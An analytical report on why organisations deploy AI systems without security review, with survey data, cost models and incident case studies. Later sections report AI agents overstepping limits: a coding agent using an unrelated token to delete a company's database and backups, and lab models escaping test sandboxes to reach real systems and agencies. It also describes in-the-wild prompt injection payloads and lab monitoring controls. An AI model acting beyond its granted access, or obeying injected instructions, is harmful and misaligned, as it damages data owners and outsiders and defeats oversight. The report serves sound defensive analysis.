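A change-control rule helps only if the team making the change knows about it and has a reason to follow it. Many organisations now have a procedure for checking AI tools, but many also admit to launching them without adequate safeguards.

### How often it happens

According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools in 2026, up from 37% in 2025. Of all organisations, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% assessed them only once, and about a third had no process for checking a tool before deployment.

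In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, which Help Net Security presented with comments from Illumio, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. About a quarter said that AI had connected to a system without security approval in the past year.

These results can both be true, because a company that launched an unprotected chatbot in 2024 and wrote a procedure in 2025 could truthfully answer yes to both questions. A company can also have a process that teams don't use for every system, or that doesn't examine design. A form that asks where a supplier stores data and which security certificates it holds would count as an assessment. The retailer could complete that form without anyone noticing that its support assistant reads strangers' emails and can issue refunds.

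Staff may not know that a process exists. In a survey described in ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management*, 65% of top executives said their organisation had tools or processes for responding to prompt injection and to tool misuse that leaks data, compared with 35% of staff and technicians. The executives may have been describing a policy that nobody had explained to the people meant to apply it. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) reports that 59 of 65 respondents at one software organisation either knew of no AI policy or were unclear about its details. Frequent users of AI were only slightly better informed than the rest.

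In an Economist Enterprise study, 90% of leaders said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, according to a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP. The security vendor Rubrik supported the study. All of the more than 800 decision-makers surveyed already had agents in use, so the figure excludes organisations that had not deployed agents.

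Security teams are involved in many deployments, but often late. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* covers a survey in which 67.8% of enterprises said a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment. The survey's publishers interpreted this as a sign that governance arrives late. It could also mean that reviews are finding real problems, but a team that lost its launch date because of a review may be slower to request another.

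### Pressure to launch

The broadest evidence on pressure from executives comes from research on responsible AI, which covers fairness, transparency and privacy as well as security. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 of them mention that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. People who argued for this work frequently met resistance from leaders when it would cost money or delay a launch. Many had to fit their evaluations into the product team's schedule, which left time for only a superficial check.

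Security reviewers may fare better than the people in these studies, because a security team usually has more authority than a fairness team and executives can easily picture a data breach. But security reviewers also ask leaders to prevent a harm that may never happen by postponing something they want, so similar resistance is likely.

Leaders can also encourage staff to skip security reviews without telling them to. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 people from 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations about shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without approval. Several interviewees described staff who took executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment before any rules existed.

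The pressure seems to be stronger in small companies. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026), an interview study of designers, found that start-ups tended to put speed and experimentation first, while larger firms required security reviews, budget approval and agreement from clients. Managers made most decisions about adopting AI, and some companies bought tools even when the productivity gains were unclear. Deng and colleagues likewise found that start-ups had more trouble supporting responsible-AI work, because they were struggling to survive and had no dedicated team.

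### AI that arrives without a project

Security teams often learn about new software because someone needs a contract or a budget. Self-service purchasing removes that step, as the AI Risk Quadrant's lead author noted about coding agents. One interviewee told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that it was "so easy right now to procure a licence". Others described administrators who could install anything, and policies that arrived after staff were already in the habit of using ChatGPT. Free accounts also initially save the organisation the cost of an approved tool.

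This explains hidden chatbots better than hidden agents. Of the 27 organisations, 26 reported shadow AI, but none reported shadow agents. Staff mostly used chatbots to draft and summarise documents, and a person read the answers. A personal chatbot may leak a customer's complaint, but it cannot pay a refund from the retailer's account.

But most of the interviewees were senior and could have missed what technical staff were building, such as the unauthorised or hidden MCP servers that Salt Labs' survey covered. The interviews took place between December 2025 and April 2026, so they may also understate how many staff have now connected agents to company systems.

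AI can also arrive in software the organisation has already bought. Interviewees told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that suppliers switched on AI features without asking, and that an update might mention AI only in small text. Employees then tried the feature for a couple of days to see what it did. One interviewee complained that suppliers changed the underlying model whenever they wanted.

When a supplier adds an AI feature to software a customer already uses, nobody at the customer launches anything, so nobody thinks to request a review. Suppose the retailer approved its help-desk software in 2023 as a place to store support tickets. Two years later, the supplier adds a button that summarises a ticket and drafts a reply. The retailer's records still list the product as approved, although it now includes a model that reads text from strangers.

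A new feature can also reveal information without changing anyone's permissions. One interviewee described an AI analysis that could expose a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule. The organisation had approved the tool and the employee's access to the data, but had not considered what analysing the data could reveal.

### Pilots that become permanent

A developer building a prototype usually takes whatever access is quickest to get. tianpan.co's *The AI Feature Your CTO Funded*, a personal blog post, argues that these shortcuts become the final design. In its example, executives fund an AI feature in January, and lawyers give it only a light review in March because it is a prototype. Security staff first examine it in late July. By then, the feature has the permissions of the prototype's account, and its data goes to whichever systems were easiest to connect. The team needs a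 quarter to rebuild the feature.

According to the post, a new payment system would get a brief security review at the design stage, but AI features miss this step because they look like research. The post offers no data, but the retailer's email permission, granted for a trial with a single courier, shows how easily a review could be missed.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues provide some evidence that pilots start without the organisation's knowledge. A few interviewees had colleagues who built their own systems to search documents and add passages to a prompt. The organisation found out only when the builders wanted to share them. The interviewees described these systems as local experiments, so this evidence doesn't show how many pilots become permanent.

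Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that organisations plan to restrict a new agent once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes". He said they find it hard to define what the agent should be allowed to do, and don't want to disrupt the work that made it useful. Waiting has some merit, because a few weeks of logs would show which permissions the agent needs, but by then people may depend on the unnecessary ones too.

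### Reviews that take longer than releases

Some teams skip a review because its findings would come too late. Aikido Security's *State of AI in Pentesting* surveyed 200 security leaders and 200 engineering leaders at companies that run their software in the cloud. Of these, 76% release significant changes at least weekly, but only 21% check security on every release. An average penetration test takes 2.6 weeks and costs about €25,000. A team that releases every working day would put out 13 versions in that time. In the survey, 48% of respondents said findings were often or always out of date when they arrived.

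The survey also asked whether the time that testing takes has a large negative effect on release decisions, either by delaying a release or by making the team ship with a known risk:

| How often the team releases | Share reporting a large negative effect |
|---|---|
| Several times a day | 92% |
| Daily | 80% |
| Weekly | 54% |
| Monthly or less | 45% |

Aikido gives the overall share as 64% in one place and 51% in another. It also sells automated penetration testing, so it benefits if readers conclude that manual testing is too slow.

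The software used to build agents can change even faster. Help Net Security reports that seven of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracked released updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. At that rate, the project would put out 126 releases during a six-week review.

But teams don't have to repeat a design review for each release, because the input channels, permissions and exit routes may stay the same through a hundred releases. If three of the 126 releases add a tool or an input channel, only those three need another look at the design. Frequent releases are therefore a better reason to automate testing than to skip a design review.

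A queue for reviews is harder to avoid. If product teams submit thirty systems a year and the security team can review seventeen, the backlog grows by thirteen each year. Other work, such as patching, may lengthen the queue. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects* reports a survey by the security company CybaVerse in which most security professionals expected models such as Claude Mythos to increase their patching work. More than two-thirds said their employer lacked the budget for it.

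### Mistaking injection for a bug

OWASP, like David C, considers the cause of prompt injection architectural, so a patch cannot remove it. But developers are used to releasing software with undiscovered bugs and fixing them later. A team that thinks prompt injection is another such bug can reasonably decide to launch now and patch when someone reports a problem.

Security advisories may encourage the mistake. OWASP counted 57 for the workflow platform n8n and 22 for Claude Code. A developer who installs each update promptly may believe the problem is under control. An update can fix the flaw that a researcher reported, but text from strangers may still reach a model that can use the company's tools.

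The evidence that teams think this way is indirect. Most respondents to the survey of 1,100 agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked to name their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which ranked last, while guardrails ranked near the top. This could mean that respondents trust the model too much, or that guardrails are easier to set up, as Nandakumara's explanation suggests.

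A team may also run a security tool without understanding its result. Deng and colleagues cite research in which data scientists put too much trust in charts meant to explain a model's behaviour. In another study, developers ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant. Similarly, the retailer's developers could run an injection scanner, see that the assistant passed, and conclude that its refund permission was safe.

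### When nobody has to ask for a review

If a system has no named owner, nobody has the job of requesting a review. Even when someone is responsible, they may not decide whether to launch. Aikido asked who approves risky releases and who is held accountable for them. The most common answers were executive leadership for approval (35%) and security leadership for accountability (29%).

When the security team was accountable for an AI problem, it had made the decision alone in 34% of cases and jointly with engineering in 21%. Executives or someone else had decided in the other 45%. An executive who won't have to answer for a breach has little reason to wait for a review, while the security team has good reason to want one but may be unable to insist on it.

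When Aikido asked whether an organisation had needed to "stop, restrict, or roll back AI-driven behavior" in the past year, 76% of respondents said yes. ITPro's headline suggests that security concerns often stop AI projects, but the question was broader than that, and switching off one tool for an afternoon would count. The figure therefore doesn't show that security teams can stop a launch.

### Past luck read as safety

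An organisation that skips a review and suffers no harm has less reason to hold the next one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". People relax a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the relaxed rule becomes normal. For example, before the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986, other shuttle flights had returned safely with damaged booster seals, and managers had come to accept the damage.

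The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea of the normalization of deviance to AI. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommends Rehberger's essay, shares his concern, and wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection without headline-grabbing cases of real economic harm.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found a similar pattern with shadow AI. Their interviewees knew that staff had uploaded confidential documents to public chatbots, and one organisation's monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. But several interviewees called the incidents minor, and one said their organisation had not seen enough risk to justify drastic action. They may have been right about each incident, but the organisation risks coming to accept such uploads without anyone having decided that they are acceptable.

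A clean record is weak evidence of safety when an organisation has launched only a few systems. Suppose a company launches ten systems without review, and each has an independent 4% chance of causing a serious loss. The chance that none does is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. Even if the risk were 20% for each system, the chance would still be about 11%. After ten launches without a serious loss, the company's managers could easily conclude that the reviews were unnecessary.

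A company that has run a thousand similar systems for years without a loss can reasonably believe that the risk is low, provided it would have noticed a loss. But few companies have that many systems, and a clean record may leave out thefts that nobody detected.

### Why a sensible team may skip a worthwhile review

Teams can skip reviews even when they understand the danger perfectly well. Suppose a six-week review of the retailer's assistant would cost £300,000 by delaying the launch, or £50,000 a week. The review would remove a 4% chance of a £10 million loss. For the company, the gain from the review is

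company's gain = p × L − C

where p is the probability removed, L is the loss and C is the cost of the delay. The expected loss avoided is 4% of £10 million, or £400,000, so the company gains £100,000.

The product team sees different figures. Its managers judge it by its launch date, so it bears the full cost of the delay. But it would bear only 5% of a loss, because most of the cost would fall on customer service, the legal department and the company as a whole. If s is the team's share of the loss,

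team's gain = s × p × L − C

The team avoids an expected loss of only £20,000 at a cost of £300,000, which leaves it £280,000 worse off.

A two-week review would cost £100,000 in delay. It might find everything the longer review would, or it might remove only three-quarters of the risk:

| | Six weeks | Two weeks, same risk removed | Two weeks, three-quarters of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
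| Cost of delay | £300,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Expected loss avoided | £400,000 | £400,000 | £300,000 |
| Company's gain | £100,000 | £300,000 | £200,000 |
| Team's gain | −£280,000 | −£80,000 | −£85,000 |
| Share of the loss at which the team would break even | 75% | 25% | 33% |

The company does better with the shorter review than with the six-week one even if the shorter review misses a quarter of the risk, and it is equally well off if the shorter review misses half. But the team loses in every case, so making reviews faster does not by itself give it a reason to ask for one. If the team bears 5% of the loss, it would accept a delay of at most about two working days.

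The retailer could avoid penalising the team for the delay by moving the launch target back two weeks whenever the team requests a review. It could also start the review while developers are still building the assistant. If the review then delayed the launch by two days instead of two weeks, the team would gain about as much from the review as it lost from the delay.

The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 4%, which nobody could measure for a new assistant. At 2%, the six-week review would cost the retailer £100,000 more than it saved, while a two-week review that removed the same risk would still save £100,000 overall. The calculation leaves out the reviewer's pay and any harm to customers that the retailer doesn't have to pay for, and it assumes that the retailer acts on the findings.

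### When skipping is reasonable

The same calculation shows when a full review isn't worthwhile. If a system could cause a loss of at most £50,000, removing a 4% chance of that loss is worth £2,000. That might pay for a few hours of a reviewer's time, but not for a two-week delay. The summariser of public product reviews is this kind of system, and the short review described earlier is enough for it. A team can also reasonably skip an individual review if it builds from an approved design and changes nothing that the approval depends on.

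Sometimes delaying a launch for a security review does serious harm. If the retailer's telephone system failed in December, the retailer might need the assistant immediately to tell customers where their parcels were. It could launch the assistant without the refund tool, restrict each search to the records of the customer who wrote in, and review the design within two weeks.

The person who decides to skip a review should be accountable for any resulting loss, as well as for delays. In the invented example, the team would skip all three versions of the review, even though the company would want them done. Some of the organisations that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied had a formal exception process in which someone accepted the risk. The retailer could use a similar process and give each exception an end date. The security team would then at least know that the system existed.

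### Matching the remedy to the cause

No one has measured how much each cause contributes, and there is little evidence on which remedies work. Only two of the papers Deng and colleagues reviewed reported controlled experiments. The remedies below are therefore based mainly on reasoning about the causes.

| Cause | Remedy that addresses it | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from executives | The executive who sets the launch date signs for the remaining risk | They may sign without reading |
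| Self-service purchase | Offer a good approved tool and monitor the use of others | Staff can use personal phones |
| Features added by suppliers | Require notice in the contract and keep new AI features off until someone checks them | A large supplier may refuse |
| Pilots that become permanent | Hold a short review before a pilot gets real data, and give its credentials an end date | Someone may renew them out of habit |
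| Review queues | Use approved designs and short reviews for low-risk systems | Unusual systems still have to wait |
| Mistaking injection for a bug | Show the team what an attacker could do with its own system's tools | New developers need to see it too |
| No named owner | Issue no credentials without an owner's name | The owner may change jobs |
| Past luck | Record near misses, and test the system even when nothing has gone wrong | Staff may not report them |

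A remedy aimed at the wrong cause can waste a lot of money. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but doesn't catch a feature that a supplier switched on, because nobody submits it for review. Training helps developers who think a patch will fix prompt injection, but not a team that already understands the danger and bears only 5% of the cost.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found more support for offering staff an alternative to self-service purchase than for blocking it. Many of the organisations had introduced an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, and interviewees thought this reduced but didn't end the use of other tools. Several warned that a strict ban would push staff onto personal devices, where the organisation couldn't see what they used. Yet the only organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively. Its ban may have worked,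 or staff may have kept using the tools where the organisation couldn't see.

Deng and colleagues identify four arguments that practitioners use to win support when they face pressure from executives: less effort, long-term profit and reputation, customer demand, and regulation. Regulation appears to be a powerful argument, especially in companies that already have a legal or compliance department. Arguments about profit can backfire, because practitioners in many of the studies thought these arguments led to superficial compliance. A security team could reduce the product team's effort by drawing the data flow diagram itself instead of asking them to fill in a long form.

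An organisation with dozens of unreviewed agents may not be able to apply all these remedies at once. Nandakumara advises starting with the agent that can reach data the organisation must not lose, without waiting for a complete inventory. Within the current quarter, its owner lists the three or four things the agent needs to do and limits it to those actions, systems and data. A more dangerous agent may still be undiscovered, so the search should continue in the meantime. At the retailer, the first agent would be the support assistant, and the list could be as short as finding the sender's order, replying to the sender, and asking staff to approve a refund.

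## Whether reviews would have prevented the known incidents

Restricting an agent to three or four actions takes time and annoys its users, so an organisation needs some reason to think that reviews prevent harm. The obvious place to look is published incidents, which include the two injection attacks described earlier, EchoLeak and the GitHub case. In other incidents in 2026, which involved no injection, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, and models under test at several AI laboratories broke into outside systems.

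### A fair test

For each incident, it helps to know which review question applied to the fault, whether that question could have been answered before launch, whether the public record shows a review, and who found the fault.

Hindsight makes almost any fault look obvious. Someone who knows that EchoLeak's data left through a Microsoft Teams service can easily find that service in a diagram, but before the incident it was just one more approved address. A fairer test allows only questions that a reviewer would ask about any system, such as who can write to an input channel or what a credential permits. Even this test tends to overstate what a review would have caught, because reviewers now ask those questions partly because of incidents like EchoLeak.

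Finding a fault doesn't prevent harm unless someone acts on it. The chance that a review prevents an incident is

P(prevented) = P(asked) × P(answered correctly) × P(acted on)

where each probability assumes that the step before it succeeded. If the chances were 90%, 70% and 60%, the review would prevent about 38% of such incidents. These numbers are invented, but the real cases differ in which step was most likely to fail.

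| Case | Review question | Review on the public record? | Who found the fault? | Visible before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (2025) | Can a stranger's email share a prompt with private files, and can data leave without a click? | Published accounts describe filters but no review | Aim Labs, an outside team | The shared prompt, yes; the exact exit route, probably not |
| GitHub MCP (2025) | Which repositories can the agent open while it reads strangers' issues? | Invariant Labs mentions none | Invariant Labs, an outside team | Yes, in the credential's settings |
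| PocketOS (2026) | What can each credential within the agent's reach do, and can it delete the backups? | Press accounts mention none | The company, after the deletion | Yes, but the credential was in an unrelated file |
| Anthropic's tests (2026) | Can the test environment reach the internet, and who has checked? | Press accounts mention none | Anthropic, in old test records | Yes, to anyone who tried the connection |
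| OpenAI's tests (2026) | What could a model reach if it got past the network limits, and who would notice? | Press accounts mention none | OpenAI disclosed the largest breach; outsiders found another case | Partly, because limits existed and looked adequate |

Companies rarely publish their security reviews, so the lack of a published review doesn't prove that none took place. If Microsoft still put products that handle personal information through its full security process, as it did in 2005, Copilot's reviewers may have noticed that strangers' emails shared a prompt with private files and accepted the risk because of the filters. The review would then have failed to prevent EchoLeak at the last step, when the reviewers accepted the risk.

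In principle, a review could have prevented the GitHub incident more easily. The credential's settings showed which repositories the agent could reach, and limiting it to one would have been a minor inconvenience for most users. But a developer can connect GitHub's server to an agent without involving anyone else, so a review might never have taken place.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing changes, when it deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups attached to it. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

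*A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup’s Saturday Morning Operations* (2026), published by the security vendor Secure.com, explains how the agent got from the copy to the real database. The agent ran into a mismatched credential and, without being asked, looked for a fix. In a file unrelated to its task, it found an access token for Railway, the service that hosted PocketOS's data. Someone had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it allowed any operation, including deletion.

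The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS had not realised the token was so powerful, and that the company eventually got its data back. The article advises caution about the details because some of them come from the chatbot's own account of what it did.

A reviewer who asked for the agent's credentials would probably have received a list of those its developers meant it to use, which wouldn't have included this token. To find it, the reviewer would have had to search every file the agent could read and work out what each key allowed. The problem with the backups would have been easier to find. They were in the same storage volume as the live data, so anyone who asked where they were kept could have seen that one deletion would destroy both. A second copy elsewhere would have limited the damage whichever token the agent used.

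The deletion took nine seconds, which is too little time for a person watching the logs to stop it. The incident is good evidence against relying on monitoring for a system that can delete data. It is weaker evidence for individual reviews, because a standard design that ran coding agents in a sandbox without access to live credentials would have worked equally well and might suit a small company better.

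### Test environments with a way out

To test how well their models can attack computer systems, AI laboratories give them practice targets in a closed environment. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had reached real systems during such tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. After Anthropic found a fourth case, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that all four came from evaluations built by the same partner.

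The faults were an open network connection and uncertainty about who should close it. Reading the documents would probably not have revealed either, since even the model's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access. A reviewer could have found the connection by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine, the check recommended earlier for any agent that runs code.

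Anthropic had considered part of the problem. It says the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. That protected Anthropic from its own models but did not protect anyone outside the company. The models also ran without the monitoring Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, so the network limit mattered more than it would have for a released product.

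OpenAI's case, the Hugging Face breach described earlier, is harder for a reviewer to catch because the models got past network limits that were already in place. A reviewer could have correctly confirmed that the limits existed and still missed the danger. Asking what the models could reach if the limits failed would be more useful, and it applies David C's worst-case assumption to the network.

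In the fourth Anthropic case, the model's task had become impossible and it repeatedly tried to abandon it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that a fault in the test software kept the session running until the model had used up its budget. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a section on difficult tasks "without a safe exit", so the problem may not be limited to Anthropic. A reviewer can test for it by giving an agent a task it can't complete. The retailer's assistant, for instance, should pass a complaint about a nonexistent order to staff instead of trying one tool after another.

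### What the laboratories found when they looked back

On 23 July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began what amounted to a retroactive review of its test records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. Staff and software went through 141,006 test sessions and found three incidents, the earliest from April.

Anthropic's first search left out a set of sessions and missed an incident from January, according to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*, a Reuters report. Anthropic found the omission in August, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and reported in September that there were no cases beyond the four.

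A month later, Anthropic reported many more problems of other kinds. The earlier searches had concentrated on cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. When Anthropic also examined its training environments, its staff's use of Claude and tests that used live websites, it found models that had run commands on an outside server, got around access restrictions and sent forms to real government agencies. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) says that Anthropic considered the harm minor. Anthropic decided to cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

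The September result was reassuring only about the kind of incident Anthropic had searched for. The retailer could make the same mistake by searching its assistant's logs for emails to strange addresses, finding none, and missing six months of wrong refunds.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier change, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked recent tests run with its own sandbox software. It found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic has engaged METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and employees.

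OpenAI began what it called an "extensive" review of its models' activity, Mint reports. By late September it was examining cases from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months, and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

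Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by the start of October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of the activity involved only unusual use of public websites, so not all of these organisations were necessarily harmed. Outsiders found at least one case before OpenAI disclosed it, when a group called Nightingale Collective reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki.

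Mitiga's co-founder writes in TechRadar that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model in May. A company whose systems an agent has entered may therefore have to rely on its own logs to learn what happened.

### The US guidance on test environments

In October, NIST and its partner agencies published ten practices that respond directly to these incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the US government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for such environments.

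Its main network control is a strict list of permitted addresses, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. National Law Review adds that the agencies want testers to discard each environment after one use and to design controls that assume agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. Testers should also place "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent gets outside its intended limits. The list and gateway would have exposed Anthropic's open connection, and the canaries might have given early warning of the escape at OpenAI.

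The agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems, but Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that the laboratories rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. Anthropic's classifier is a compromise in which software makes the first decision and a person is told about it. Better monitoring, whether by AI or by people, would still not have found the January incident if nobody had included its sessions in the search.

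It is too early to say whether the guidance will prevent incidents. It is voluntary, and the agencies wrote it knowing how the past incidents had happened, so its close match to those incidents does not prove it will work against future ones.

### How often attackers try

No case in the table involves a criminal using prompt injection on a victim. Researchers demonstrated the first two, and the others involved no injection. If real attacks were very rare, a review aimed at them might not be worth doing.

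Google searched for prompt injection attempts in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. It looked for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Most matches were articles about prompt injection. Many of the genuine attempts were pranks, requests for a helpful summary, or efforts to make AI assistants recommend a business. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but Google found little sophistication in these and thought most were experiments by individual website owners.

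Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email, which is the channel that matters most to the retailer. A search for typical phrases would miss an email like EchoLeak's, which read like an ordinary request to a person. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

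Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten examples that the security vendor Forcepoint found on live websites in 2026. One gave an AI agent step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Others contained instructions to provide a secret key, delete files, or direct donations to a payment link. Sewani concludes that attackers are using the technique, but he does not identify any agent that obeyed or anyone who lost money. Some of the ten look harmless. One page had instructions for AI systems to credit its author and repeat the word "cows", and another had instructions not to reveal "the flag", which is what competitors look for in a hacking contest.

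The evidence of losses is better elsewhere, though still thin. Straiker reported that the ClawHub skills described earlier emptied users' cryptocurrency wallets. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports an average loss of $5.89 million from prompt injection attacks among organisations surveyed for the company's 2026 study of data breaches. That average may rest on few cases. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 21% of 602 breached organisations, or about 126, had an incident involving an AI model or application. The most common types of incident each accounted for 27%. If that is a share of the 126, at most about 34 organisations had a prompt injection incident.

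### What IBM's breach figures can and can't show

People who favour reviewing AI systems are most likely to quote IBM's figures on access controls. In the 2025 edition of its report, 13% of organisations reported breaches of AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls (IBM, 2025). In the 2026 edition, the share that lacked them was 92%.

It is tempting to conclude that missing controls cause breaches. But if 92% of organisations without an AI breach also lacked the controls, the controls would have made no difference. What matters is how much more often breaches happen without controls than with them. Using the 92%, the ratio of the two breach rates is

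R = (0.92 / 0.08) × (1 − q) / q

where q is the share of all comparable organisations that lack the controls. The result depends entirely on q:

| Share of all organisations without controls (q) | AI breach rate without controls, relative to the rate with them (R) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 times as high |
| 80% | 2.9 times as high |
| 92% | The same |
| 97% | About a third as high |

The 2026 edition offers a possible value for q. Only 40% of the organisations studied used access controls on AI models and data, which suggests that the breach rate was nearly eight times as high without controls. There are several reasons to distrust that result.

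All 602 organisations had suffered a data breach, so the figures compare those that had an AI breach with those that had another kind, and leave out organisations that had neither. The 40% may also come from a different question, since an organisation can have access controls without having "proper" ones. People whose AI system has just been breached are also more likely to call its controls inadequate, which would raise the ratio even if the controls were identical. The ratio could also be too low, because an organisation that hardly uses AI has little need for AI access controls and little chance of an AI breach.

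Organisations with good access controls probably do other things well, such as installing updates promptly, and any of these might explain a lower breach rate. Emerging Europe notes that the sample is not statistical, the data is self-reported, and the study doesn't establish causes. IBM also sells the kinds of product that the findings favour.

Even a reliable figure would be weak evidence about design reviews. The controls IBM counts include multifactor authentication and role-based permissions, which mostly determine who may use an AI system. They would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to use Copilot and to read the files. A strict approval process for AI deployments is closer to a design review, and 38% of the organisations had one in 2026, down from 45% a year earlier. It would be more useful to compare the rates of AI incidents at organisations with and without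 such a process.

According to IBM, many of the AI breaches began with a compromised connection to other software, a vulnerable application or a badly configured cloud service. A design review examines all three, so it could plausibly find these faults, but IBM's account doesn't show how often it would.

### The missing comparison

In March 2026 Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, said that no large long-term studies had yet compared incident rates between organisations that adopt specific technical controls for agents and those that rely on broad governance rules. The field was "too nascent for that kind of controlled comparison", he told Help Net Security in *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*. He thinks specific controls will prove better, as multifactor authentication did in ordinary security. He also co-founded Virtue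 AI, which has published a case study on such controls, so acknowledging the lack of comparative studies goes against his commercial interest.

A review queue would make a controlled study possible. When more systems are waiting than the security team can review, a lottery is a fair way to choose which go first. Researchers could pool the queues of many organisations and compare the systems reviewed early with those still waiting. They would exclude any system that could obviously cause severe harm, such as the retailer's support assistant with its original permissions, because its owner should restrict it at once. They could also assign some of the remaining teams a standard design instead of a review, to test that alternative.

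Serious incidents are rare, so the study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

systems, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that suffer an incident without and with a review. If reviews cut the yearly rate from 4% to 2%, each group would need about 1,140 systems. It would need still more if systems in the same organisation tended to fail together, which is likely when they share a security team.

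Test attacks would give an answer sooner. Six months after launch, testers who don't know which systems had a review could send each system the same set of harmless injected instructions and record what it does. If the attacks succeeded against 30% of unreviewed systems and 15% of reviewed ones, about 120 systems in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The testers should also record how much damage each successful attack could have done, because a review may limit the damage, for example by removing the refund tool, without making the model harder to fool.

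Reviewed systems might appear to have more incidents than unreviewed ones only because reviewers often recommend better logging, which makes incidents easier to notice. The researchers could avoid this bias by counting incidents in records that exist for every system, such as the payment provider's list of refunds.

A smaller study could control for hindsight bias. Researchers would collect pre-launch design documents and settings from systems that later failed and systems that didn't, and remove identifying details. Reviewers who didn't know the outcomes would then say what they would change. If they flagged the fault in most of the systems that failed but raised equally serious objections to most of the others, their warnings would be of little help in deciding which launches to delay.
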